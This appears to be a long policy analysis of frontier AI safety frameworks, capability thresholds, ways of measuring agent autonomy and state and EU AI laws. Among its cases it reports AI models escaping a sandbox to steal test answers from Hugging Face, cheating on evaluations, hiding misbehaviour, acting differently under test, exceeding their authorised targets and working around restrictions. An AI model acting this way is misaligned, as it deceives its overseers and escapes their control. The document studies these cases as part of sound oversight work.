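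The company also dropped persuasion as a category and stopped using its "low" and "medium" levels, saying those levels had played no part in its work. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that a preparedness framework exists to track risks long before they become problems. Removing the lower levels seems harmless if nothing depended on them, but once the company stops tracking an ability, it no longer has to decide when that ability has become dangerous.

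According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the old version of the framework promised that independent third parties would audit OpenAI's scorecards, a promise the company had not kept. The new version provides for outside testing only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it. The critique calls this "weaker but more honest". It also accuses OpenAI of dropping a commitment to test specially trained versions of its models and failing to highlight the change.

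### Was the break-in "Critical"?

The Hugging Face break-in led to a second argument about wording. OpenAI's models had escaped a locked-down test environment through a previously unknown security flaw, then broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, reports that several experts thought the models had reached Critical, OpenAI's highest cybersecurity rating. That rating would have required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards.

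A model can reach Critical in two ways. One is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought a plain reading covered the break-in, but conceded that OpenAI could dispute this if the flaws were not severe enough. The other is to devise and carry out a "novel" attack on a well-defended ("hardened") target, given only a general goal. The break-in looks closer to that description, since nobody had told the models how to attack Hugging Face or even to attack it. But OpenAI doesn't define "novel" or "hardened", so it could dispute that too.

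OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the rating and promised a technical report instead. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, but did not explain why the break-in fell short of Critical. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network had asked for that explanation, and OpenAI could have given it with little effort.

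The lower rating probably benefited OpenAI less than critics assumed, because the company paused some of its training anyway. It is also unclear how precise OpenAI could have been in advance, since few people in 2025 could have listed the kinds of flaw that a dangerous model would exploit. However, OpenAI wrote in the framework that it expected to update the text before any model reached Critical, and Astra reached that level under the old text.

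### Anthropic moves its research threshold

Anthropic's text has become more precise, but its revisions raise a different complaint. Version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from March 2025, set its first research threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The current substitution test requires a model that could replace all of the company's research staff. A model that could do a junior researcher's job but not a senior one's would have crossed the 2025 threshold but would not meet the current test.

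There are good reasons for the change. "Entry-level researcher" is a poor measure once AI does most of the routine work, because the company will hire juniors to do something else. Anthropic is also worried about a sudden increase in the pace of progress, which its current policy measures directly. Critics can't fairly call the threshold vague, but they can fairly object that Anthropic raised this part of it as its models were getting better at research, and that nobody outside the company could stop it.

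The July 2026 amendment is probably less suspicious than it looks. Anthropic excluded cases in which AI only keeps progress at its usual rate, and did so one week before the date of the models assessed in its next risk report. But the exclusion applies only if the overall pace has not increased, and Anthropic's pace had increased a lot, so the amendment could hardly have kept the company from crossing a threshold it was about to cross.

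### Asking the staff

As Anthropic's models approached the top scores on its automated research tests, those tests became less useful for showing that a model had not crossed a threshold. The company then relied partly on a survey of its employees about how they used the models. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided "little evidence" about the overall risk because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.

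People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. The trial shows that answers to surveys like Anthropic's can be badly wrong, but not that Anthropic's survey was biased in the company's favour, because overestimating AI's help would make a threshold seem closer than it is.

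Whoever writes a survey has a lot of discretion. The same engineer might give very different answers to "Could this model replace you?" and "How much less would your team finish without it?" METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could fully automate the work. A survey about replacement would miss such an acceleration.

Outsiders could not easily judge the rest of the case either. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the February report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic could have gathered at least some better evidence by asking more people more detailed questions. The company did respond to this kind of criticism by giving METR much greater access later in the year.

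### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the factor used in its threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the report, which METR had read. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

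In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private report pointed to an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

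The threshold was precise here, so its wording wasn't the main problem. Anthropic published a confident statement about which side of the threshold it was on, but kept its doubts for a private version of the report, which was worded more clearly. Tesla had done something comparable when it made more modest claims to regulators than to customers.

Anthropic has a reasonable defence. The public sentence matched its best estimate, and it thought the true figure was probably lower. It also showed METR the private version and let METR publish the difference, which a company trying to mislead people would probably have avoided. But a reader of the public report had no way to know that Anthropic thought it could plausibly have crossed the threshold.

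The policy also covers progress that Anthropic "expects", and that wording was already there in August. With its estimate just below 2 and its research speeding up, Anthropic had good reason to expect 2 soon. Unless it thought the acceleration was about to level off, it could have declared the threshold met three months earlier.

### METR's own estimate

METR separately estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

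The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR estimated that scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous 19 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure near 1.3 or 3. Its estimate was lower when it included other developers' models, which METR said could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

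METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. This share matters because Anthropic's policy requires its pace to be double both its past pace and the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. Suppose the pace has exactly doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase. Without AI, Anthropic would now be working at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI has made it only 1.67 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). Anthropic would meet the first requirement but not the second. The 1.67 figure would be higher if AI was already helping during the earlier period.

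An honest analyst could therefore conclude from METR's findings that Anthropic had not yet observed the required doubling. That makes the company's caution in August easier to defend, but not the difference between its two reports.

The public can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence. The company's reason is plausible, since evidence about what made it faster could help its rivals speed up too. METR did publish a list of the important evidence it couldn't discuss. It also cautioned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, so the material would probably not have settled whether the figure was above or below 2.

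Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic therefore influenced what evidence METR could see and how much of it the public could read, although METR wrote its own conclusions.

### Expected progress, not observed progress

METR published its findings on 5 November 2026. Five days later, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met its research threshold. The company based this on expected progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

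The phrase "observe or expect" allows two readings of the same evidence, and Anthropic chose between them. But in this case its choice made extra duties apply sooner, including the logging and monitoring that its policy requires at the threshold. To avoid them, the company could have cited METR's wide range of estimates and waited.

Relying on expectations also had advantages for Anthropic. The company avoided saying that any existing model had crossed the line, or that its August report had been wrong. Investors may also like to hear that a company expects its research to speed up. An expectation is harder to test than an observation, because Anthropic's forecasts depend on data that outsiders can't see.

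The word "expect" is still useful in a safety threshold, because if Anthropic had to wait until it observed a sustained doubling, it would start its extra precautions after the acceleration had begun. The policy would be clearer if it specified how soon the company must expect the doubling and how confident it must be. "More likely than not within six months" would be easy to write, although any such figures would be somewhat arbitrary.

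### How good are the labs' excuses?

The labs' best reply is that the science is immature. Even after weeks inside Anthropic, METR had only a wide range of estimates, so it would be unfair to demand that a company know its own figure exactly. OpenAI also had no reliable test for long-range autonomy, and inventing a pass mark would not have made its testing reliable.

Precise thresholds can also be wrong. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex, the model was supposed to find a password by exploiting faulty encryption, but a mistake in the test let it find the password in a logging service's traffic. OpenAI noticed, fixed the mistake and ran the test again, but a rule based only on the score would have counted the first result as a success. A published pass mark can also tempt a company to train its model to score just below it, or to choose a test that its model is bad at.

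These replies justify vagueness about abilities much better than vagueness about rules. Nobody knows exactly how to measure long-range autonomy, but OpenAI could have said in 2025, without running an experiment, whether it intended a safeguard to depend on it. Anthropic also didn't need better science to tell the public that its estimate was very close to 2.

The labs can also point to occasions when they acted early. OpenAI strengthened its biological safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached High, and rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity without proof that it had reached that level. It was also pausing any work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements more than three weeks before it concluded, on 1 September, that the model had reached Critical. Some of this is good publicity, since calling a model dangerous implies that it is capable, but publicity is a weak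 explanation for OpenAI delaying its own research.

OpenAI's early action on cybersecurity counts against the idea that the company always picks the interpretation that suits it, but doesn't excuse a lenient reading on autonomy.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so each could have improved considerably by copying its competitors. The criteria cover risk management in general, and a framework can lose marks for omissions as well as vagueness. The study therefore supports the fourth premise (that clearer wording was available) for the industry as a whole, but it can't show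 that any particular phrase was strategic.

### Which premises hold in each case

| Case | Two readings? | Company chose or revised? | Did it help? | Clearer wording available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes | Yes | Yes, its existing monitoring was enough | Yes, and a critic had pointed out the problem |
| OpenAI: Critical rating after the break-in | Yes | Yes | Partly, since it paused some training anyway | Partly; it could at least have explained its decision |
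| Anthropic: revised research threshold | Not the main issue | Yes | Possibly | The new text is clearer |
| Anthropic: staff survey | Yes, depending on the questions | Yes | Probably | Yes, through better questions and a larger sample |
| Anthropic: August risk report | Only through "expect" | Yes | Yes, it postponed the declaration | Yes, in the private version |
| Anthropic: November declaration | Yes | Yes | In some ways, but it also added duties | Partly |

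All four premises hold for GPT-5.3-Codex, which makes it the best example of ambiguity working in a lab's favour. They don't prove that OpenAI made the sentence ambiguous for its own benefit, and its decision to add the safeguard suggests it didn't. The August risk report is more troubling, even though Anthropic's threshold was a number. Anthropic knew that its estimate was uncertain and close to the threshold, but the public version left that out.

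## Can an outsider measure an agent's autonomy?

SAE's committee said that no set of tests could prove a driving feature's level, because the level depends on the manufacturer's design. AI agents are easier to check, because a log can show, for example, whether Northgate's coding agent asked before it merged a change. A single merge made without asking would disprove the claim that the agent always asks.

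Tests can expose a false autonomy label, but they can't conclusively prove that an agent always asks permission before merging code. Suppose a testing firm watches 300 merges and the agent asks every time. An agent that failed to ask in 1% of merges would still have about a 5% chance of a clean record (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The firm can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%, but even a rate just under that would give a bank that merges 10,000 changes a year nearly 100 that nobody had approved. The result also covers only the settings and the kinds of bug that the firm tried.

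### Adding help until the agent passes

Counting merges checks only one promise, while an autonomy level describes the user's whole role. Feng and colleagues propose to measure that role with an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI can help the agent. The agent first tries a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a pass threshold, the helper gives help typical of Level 4, such as approvals. If that isn't enough, the helper adds advice typical of Level 3, and so on until the agent reaches the threshold. The helper records each contribution, and the evaluators use the record to assign a level.

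Suppose a tester gives Northgate's agent 50 bugs and sets T at 80%, or 40 bugs. The agent fixes 31 alone, 38 with approvals and 42 when the helper also gives advice. It passes only when the helper acts as a consultant, so it rates Level 3.

Northgate then switches to a stronger model, which fixes 41 bugs alone. The agent now rates Level 5, where the user only observes, even if the product still asks permission before every merge. This is hard to reconcile with Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability, because Northgate hasn't changed the design. Feng and colleagues want to measure the involvement an agent *requests*, but their procedure finds the minimum it *needs*, which is much lower for a cautious product built on a strong model.

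A tester could avoid part of this problem by counting a bug as fixed only after the merge. The product would then need approval for every fix and would rate Level 4. But the rating would depend on where the tester decided the task ends, which Feng and colleagues don't specify.

The test can also underrate an agent's autonomy. Suppose another company's agent never asks for anything and fixes 31 of the 50 bugs. It misses Level 5 because it fixes too few bugs, yet a bank that installed it could end up with 19 bad fixes that nobody had checked.

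An agent's rating also depends on T. Northgate's original agent would rate Level 5 if T were 60%, Level 4 at 75%, and no higher than Level 2 at 90%. Feng and colleagues don't give a value for T, and they describe it both as a pass rate and as a score the agent must reach on every main task. An agent that fixes 41 bugs and fails badly on nine could pass under the first description and fail under the second. Whoever sets T and picks the bugs therefore has much of the same power over the rating as whoever wrote the levels.

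Assisted evaluation is still useful to the bank because it indicates how well the agent would perform if someone removed the prompts. The tester should report that result separately from how often the product prompts the user when it runs as sold. An agent that needs help with everything takes five rounds to classify, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the tester expects and adding or removing help from there.

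### Reading the code

An outsider can learn something about an agent's autonomy without running it. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, inspected ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for assembling agents from language models. Three researchers scored each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes:

- the actions it can take;
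- how well its environment is sealed off;
- how freely its component agents interact;
- when it consults a human;
- how easily people can see what it is doing.

Some scores come almost directly from a line of code. AutoGen's human input setting determines whether an agent consults a person after every step, only about when to stop, or never. Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy score for human input, and eight got the highest score for actions because they could run arbitrary code.

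The researchers agreed fairly well overall, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much less about actions (0.30), a serious weakness because an agent's actions largely determine how much harm it can do. Developers can add their own tools or use other frameworks alongside AutoGen, so a reader who checks only the usual settings may miss some of what an agent can do.

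The setting for human input can mislead too. An agent set to consult a person after every step may still continue after a delay if its developer gave it an automatic reply. An application can also have one agent that talks to the user while several others work unsupervised. Even when the setting is read correctly, comparing agents can be hard. Cihon and colleagues could not say whether an agent that asks for approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that asks after every mouse click.

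Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as an inexpensive preliminary check, but object that it doesn't capture how users and agents interact. They are right, but code and account settings can sometimes settle a question that tests can't. If the bank's system accepts a merge only from a human reviewer's account, and the agent has no access to that account, those restrictions are better evidence that the agent can't merge code without approval than 300 clean test runs would be.

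Inspectors need to see the code, which Northgate may refuse to share, and the settings each customer uses. Cihon and colleagues found that most developers kept AutoGen's defaults, so a regulator could learn something about many products at once by checking a popular framework's defaults. The regulator would still have to check the settings of customers that changed the defaults, as the bank did.

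### How long a task can the model finish?

The best-known outside measurement of AI agents is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and records how long they take. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

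A five-hour time horizon means that an agent has an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert five hours. It doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for five hours, and when the agent succeeds, it is typically several times faster than the expert. Time horizons therefore measure capability, not autonomy. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) still uses this type of benchmark partly because it offers "a measure of AI autonomy", though AISI also calls time horizons "inexact predictors of performance".

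The figures below for the first three models come from METR's data file as of October 2026, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces. METR (2026) published the three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 hours | 66 minutes |
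| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Over 270 hours | – | – |

The choice of success rate makes a large difference. Claude Opus 4.6 has more than twice the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5, but its 80% horizon is only 21 minutes longer. A bank that can't accept failure half the time would care more about the 80% figure, while a company advertising its model would probably prefer the 50% figure.

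The ranges are wide because too few of the tasks are hard enough for the best models. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take a human at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but it still considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", Understanding AI reported. Statistical choices also affect the estimates more as models improve. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical modelling mistake had cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models.

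The fitted curve can also give odd results. The essay *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, although the model succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. It had failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

Cheating was the biggest problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but counting it as success would make the horizon more than 20 times as long. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. The problem extends beyond one company's models, since every model that AISI has tested for cheating attempted it.

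METR still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The conclusion is plausible, but an outside check is less independent when the company provides some of the main evidence.

### What users let their agents do

Usage data can show how much freedom people give their agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and with the interface other companies use to access its models. In Claude Code, the company measured how long Claude worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand of these stretches of work lasted under 25 minutes in October 2025 and over 45 minutes in January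 2026.

Anthropic compares these times with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and infers that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. The comparison is weak evidence, as Anthropic partly acknowledges, because METR's figure is the time a human would need. An agent working at seven times human speed would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes. Anthropic's better evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily and didn't jump when new models came out. This suggests that users' growing trust, more ambitious projects or changes to the product played a part.

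New users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks experienced users had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary, and it advises governments not to require approval of every action.

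That advice suits a company whose product is more convenient with fewer prompts, but it has some basis. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But a higher interruption rate doesn't show that users stepped in at the right moments.

The vendor can also change the numbers by changing the product. During the study, Claude Code asked for approval by default. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on several subscription plans to a mode that asks far less often. A repeat of the study would probably find less manual approval even if users trusted the agent no more.

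Anthropic sees much less of the agents that other companies build on its models, because it can't reliably link their separate requests into sessions. It had Claude classify almost a million individual actions, and 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. The true share may well be lower, since Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. But a customer may also have staff who review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

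Of these measures, only usage data would routinely show that the bank had turned off its approval prompts. Anthropic argues that a model, its user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent has in practice, so tests before release can't fully establish it. But outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's study without the company's records, and Northgate could choose to publish only the usage figures that made its agent look well supervised.

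### A British test of OpenAI's own rating

OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity gives outsiders something fairly definite to test, because it requires a model to work without human intervention. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, placed GPT-6 Astra at that level. Three months later, AISI published its own results for GPT-6 Astra, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

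AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network without human help in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

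The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cybersecurity safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Switching off the safeguards was reasonable, because the Critical level concerns what a model can do, not what OpenAI lets the public do with it. The head start and the lack of defenders are better reasons for caution.

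AISI considers the result to support OpenAI's Critical rating. OpenAI defines Critical in two ways, and the result best fits the definition that involves carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. The other definition requires a model to exploit flaws in many real systems, which a test on one simulated network can't establish. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in, so its result also gives OpenAI some support against critics who thought those models had already reached Critical.

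*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by another outside tester, Irregular, reached a less dramatic conclusion. It found that the model could pose meaningful risks to real systems, but its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two testers used different targets, and OpenAI's framework doesn't define "hardened". Both could therefore have measured accurately and still disagreed about whether the model had reached OpenAI's threshold.

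### Limits on outside testing

OpenAI gave METR unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version without the usual safeguards and the model's raw reasoning. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR understood that the staff were checking only for confidential information, and didn't change its conclusions. OpenAI could still have legally blocked METR from publishing any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR had more freedom to publish its conclusions about Anthropic later in the year, although Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

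Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and in September OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The calculation for Northgate's 300 merges assumes that the agent acts the same in a test as at the bank. If it asks permission more carefully when it suspects a test, even 3,000 clean merges would prove little about how it behaves at the bank.

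METR was somewhat reassured that it and OpenAI could detect Sol's cheating and its attempts to conceal misbehaviour. It would worry more if a future model showed far less of this behaviour, because the model might have learned to hide it. An agent that behaves well and one that hides its misbehaviour well could produce the same test results. METR thinks telling them apart would take deep access to a company's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test doesn't provide.

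An agent may also ignore the limits that its autonomy level depends on. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

Companies test for such behaviour themselves, but their results can differ from an outsider's. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks and found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Later in September, AISI reported that in its own simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. The tests put the model in different situations, so the two findings don't contradict each other, but a customer who had seen only OpenAI's figure would have been too confident.

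For the bank, this means a tester should check both whether the agent asks for permission and what happens when permission is refused. If a developer clicks "no" and the agent finds another way to merge, the product was never at Level 4, regardless of its settings.

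## What do AI laws leave developers to define for themselves?

California and New York require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks, and the European Union's code of practice also asks for them. All three define which companies and harms they cover, but each company still sets its own capability thresholds, chooses the tests and decides whether a model has reached a threshold.

### California defines the catastrophe

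California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of "frontier models", which are trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. It places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

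The Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- evade the control of its developer or user;
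- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

The last phrase is the closest SB 53 comes to an autonomy tier, and the Legislature didn't define it. If someone clicked "approve" once during an attack without reading anything, a court would have to decide whether that was meaningful oversight. The word "meaningful" gives the court room to find that it wasn't. That finding would be harder to justify under OpenAI's phrase, "without human intervention."

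SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it approaches "defining and assessing" thresholds, but the Act prescribes no test or pass mark, and the developer may have one tier or several. The developer must also describe how it uses third parties to assess risks, but no third party has to agree with its conclusions.

Some of the labs' thresholds may not count under SB 53. Faster AI research isn't one of the three dangers the law lists, so a company could argue that a threshold like Anthropic's, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, is outside the framework the law requires it to follow. The state could reply that the framework has to cover risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight.

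SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can also count, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents apparently injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so whether the company had to report the break-in probably depended on the deception clause, which OpenAI would have been the first to interpret.

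From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. It must favour definitions that outsiders can verify. The Legislature ordered no such review of the thresholds that companies set for themselves, which are much harder for outsiders to check than a company's revenue.

California chose this light approach deliberately. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and a California State Assembly analysis called its successor "very light-touch". The American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a good reason to keep test scores out of a statute, but a weaker reason to keep an agency from setting them, since an agency could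 revise them every year.

### New York adds a regulator

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of catastrophic risk and also leaves thresholds to the developer. But the section on frameworks in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" its thresholds. New York could reject a promise to "assess autonomy with appropriate tests" as not detailed enough, even if it might be enough in California.

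New York also has a dedicated office, DIGIT, inside its Department of Financial Services. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that DIGIT opened registration for developers on 10 November 2026. A week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

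*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) allows DIGIT to write rules to implement the Act and to consider further reporting duties. DIGIT could plausibly use this power to specify how much detail is enough. If it tried to set the thresholds itself, developers could object that the Act refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer".

*紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026) reports that a new state research centre will independently evaluate advanced AI and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. Public researchers will therefore read the thresholds closely, though they can't rewrite them.

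### Europe wants the tiers in advance

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The definition, which the compliance firm Emergo by UL quotes, covers serious effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It is broader than the American definitions and sets no threshold for deaths or damage. The Act presumes a model is covered if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American compute threshold.

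Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes one way to comply. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) were among those who wrote the safety chapter. The code is voluntary, as its chairs say in a statement on ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but the Act still applies to Meta.

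Companies that sign the code set their own criteria for acceptable risk and then decide whether to proceed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises the relevant measure as requiring "clear and measurable thresholds" for each risk. Google DeepMind would struggle to meet that requirement if it used its phrase "substantially accelerating" as an EU risk tier without adding a number.

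CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that a company chooses how much risk it will accept but has to choose beforehand, so it can't become more tolerant just before a launch. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls this "pre-commitment". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) adds that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much they will take. These are real advantages, though a company can avoid some of this discipline by revising its tiers between launches.

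METR (2025) published a template framework for companies that follow the code, with example wording and blanks to fill in. In one section, the company estimates when its models will reach higher tiers. A developer that used every heading in the template would still have to write the tiers itself.

The EU differs most from the two states in what happens if those tiers are too lax. Under SB 53, California can penalise a company for not following its own framework, but the law sets no minimum standard for the framework's thresholds. The AI Act requires companies to reduce systemic risk regardless of what is in their frameworks, so a company could follow its own tiers and still break EU law. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and demand changes.

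| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines from August 2026 under the Act's timetable |
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Who writes the capability thresholds | Developer | Developer | Developer, in advance and in measurable terms |
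| Who decides that a model has crossed one | Developer | Developer | Developer, but the Commission can run its own evaluation |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Does enforcement reward vague promises?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act allow a fine if a large developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The laws make a voluntary promise legally binding, but the developer chooses how demanding that promise is.

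Suppose Northgate grows large enough to train its own frontier model. Its safety team drafts this rule: "If a model completes 40 of our 50 simulated attacks without help, no employee will use it without live monitoring." A lawyer suggests replacing it with "Models with significant autonomous capability will receive appropriate oversight." The model then completes 43 attacks, and an engineer runs it unmonitored overnight. If Northgate had adopted the safety team's rule, the attorney general could prove a breach with two log files. Under the lawyer's version, the state would need experts to argue about what "significant" and "appropriate" mean, and Northgate would hire its own experts to dispute them.

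If the state had a 90% chance of winning the clear case and a 10% chance of winning the vague one, Northgate's expected fine would fall from $900,000 to $100,000. The lawyer's advice makes sense, but the saving is small for a company that earns over $500 million a year. The maximum fine for one violation in California is less than 0.2% of that. Northgate would probably worry more about the headlines and customers who read the judgment.

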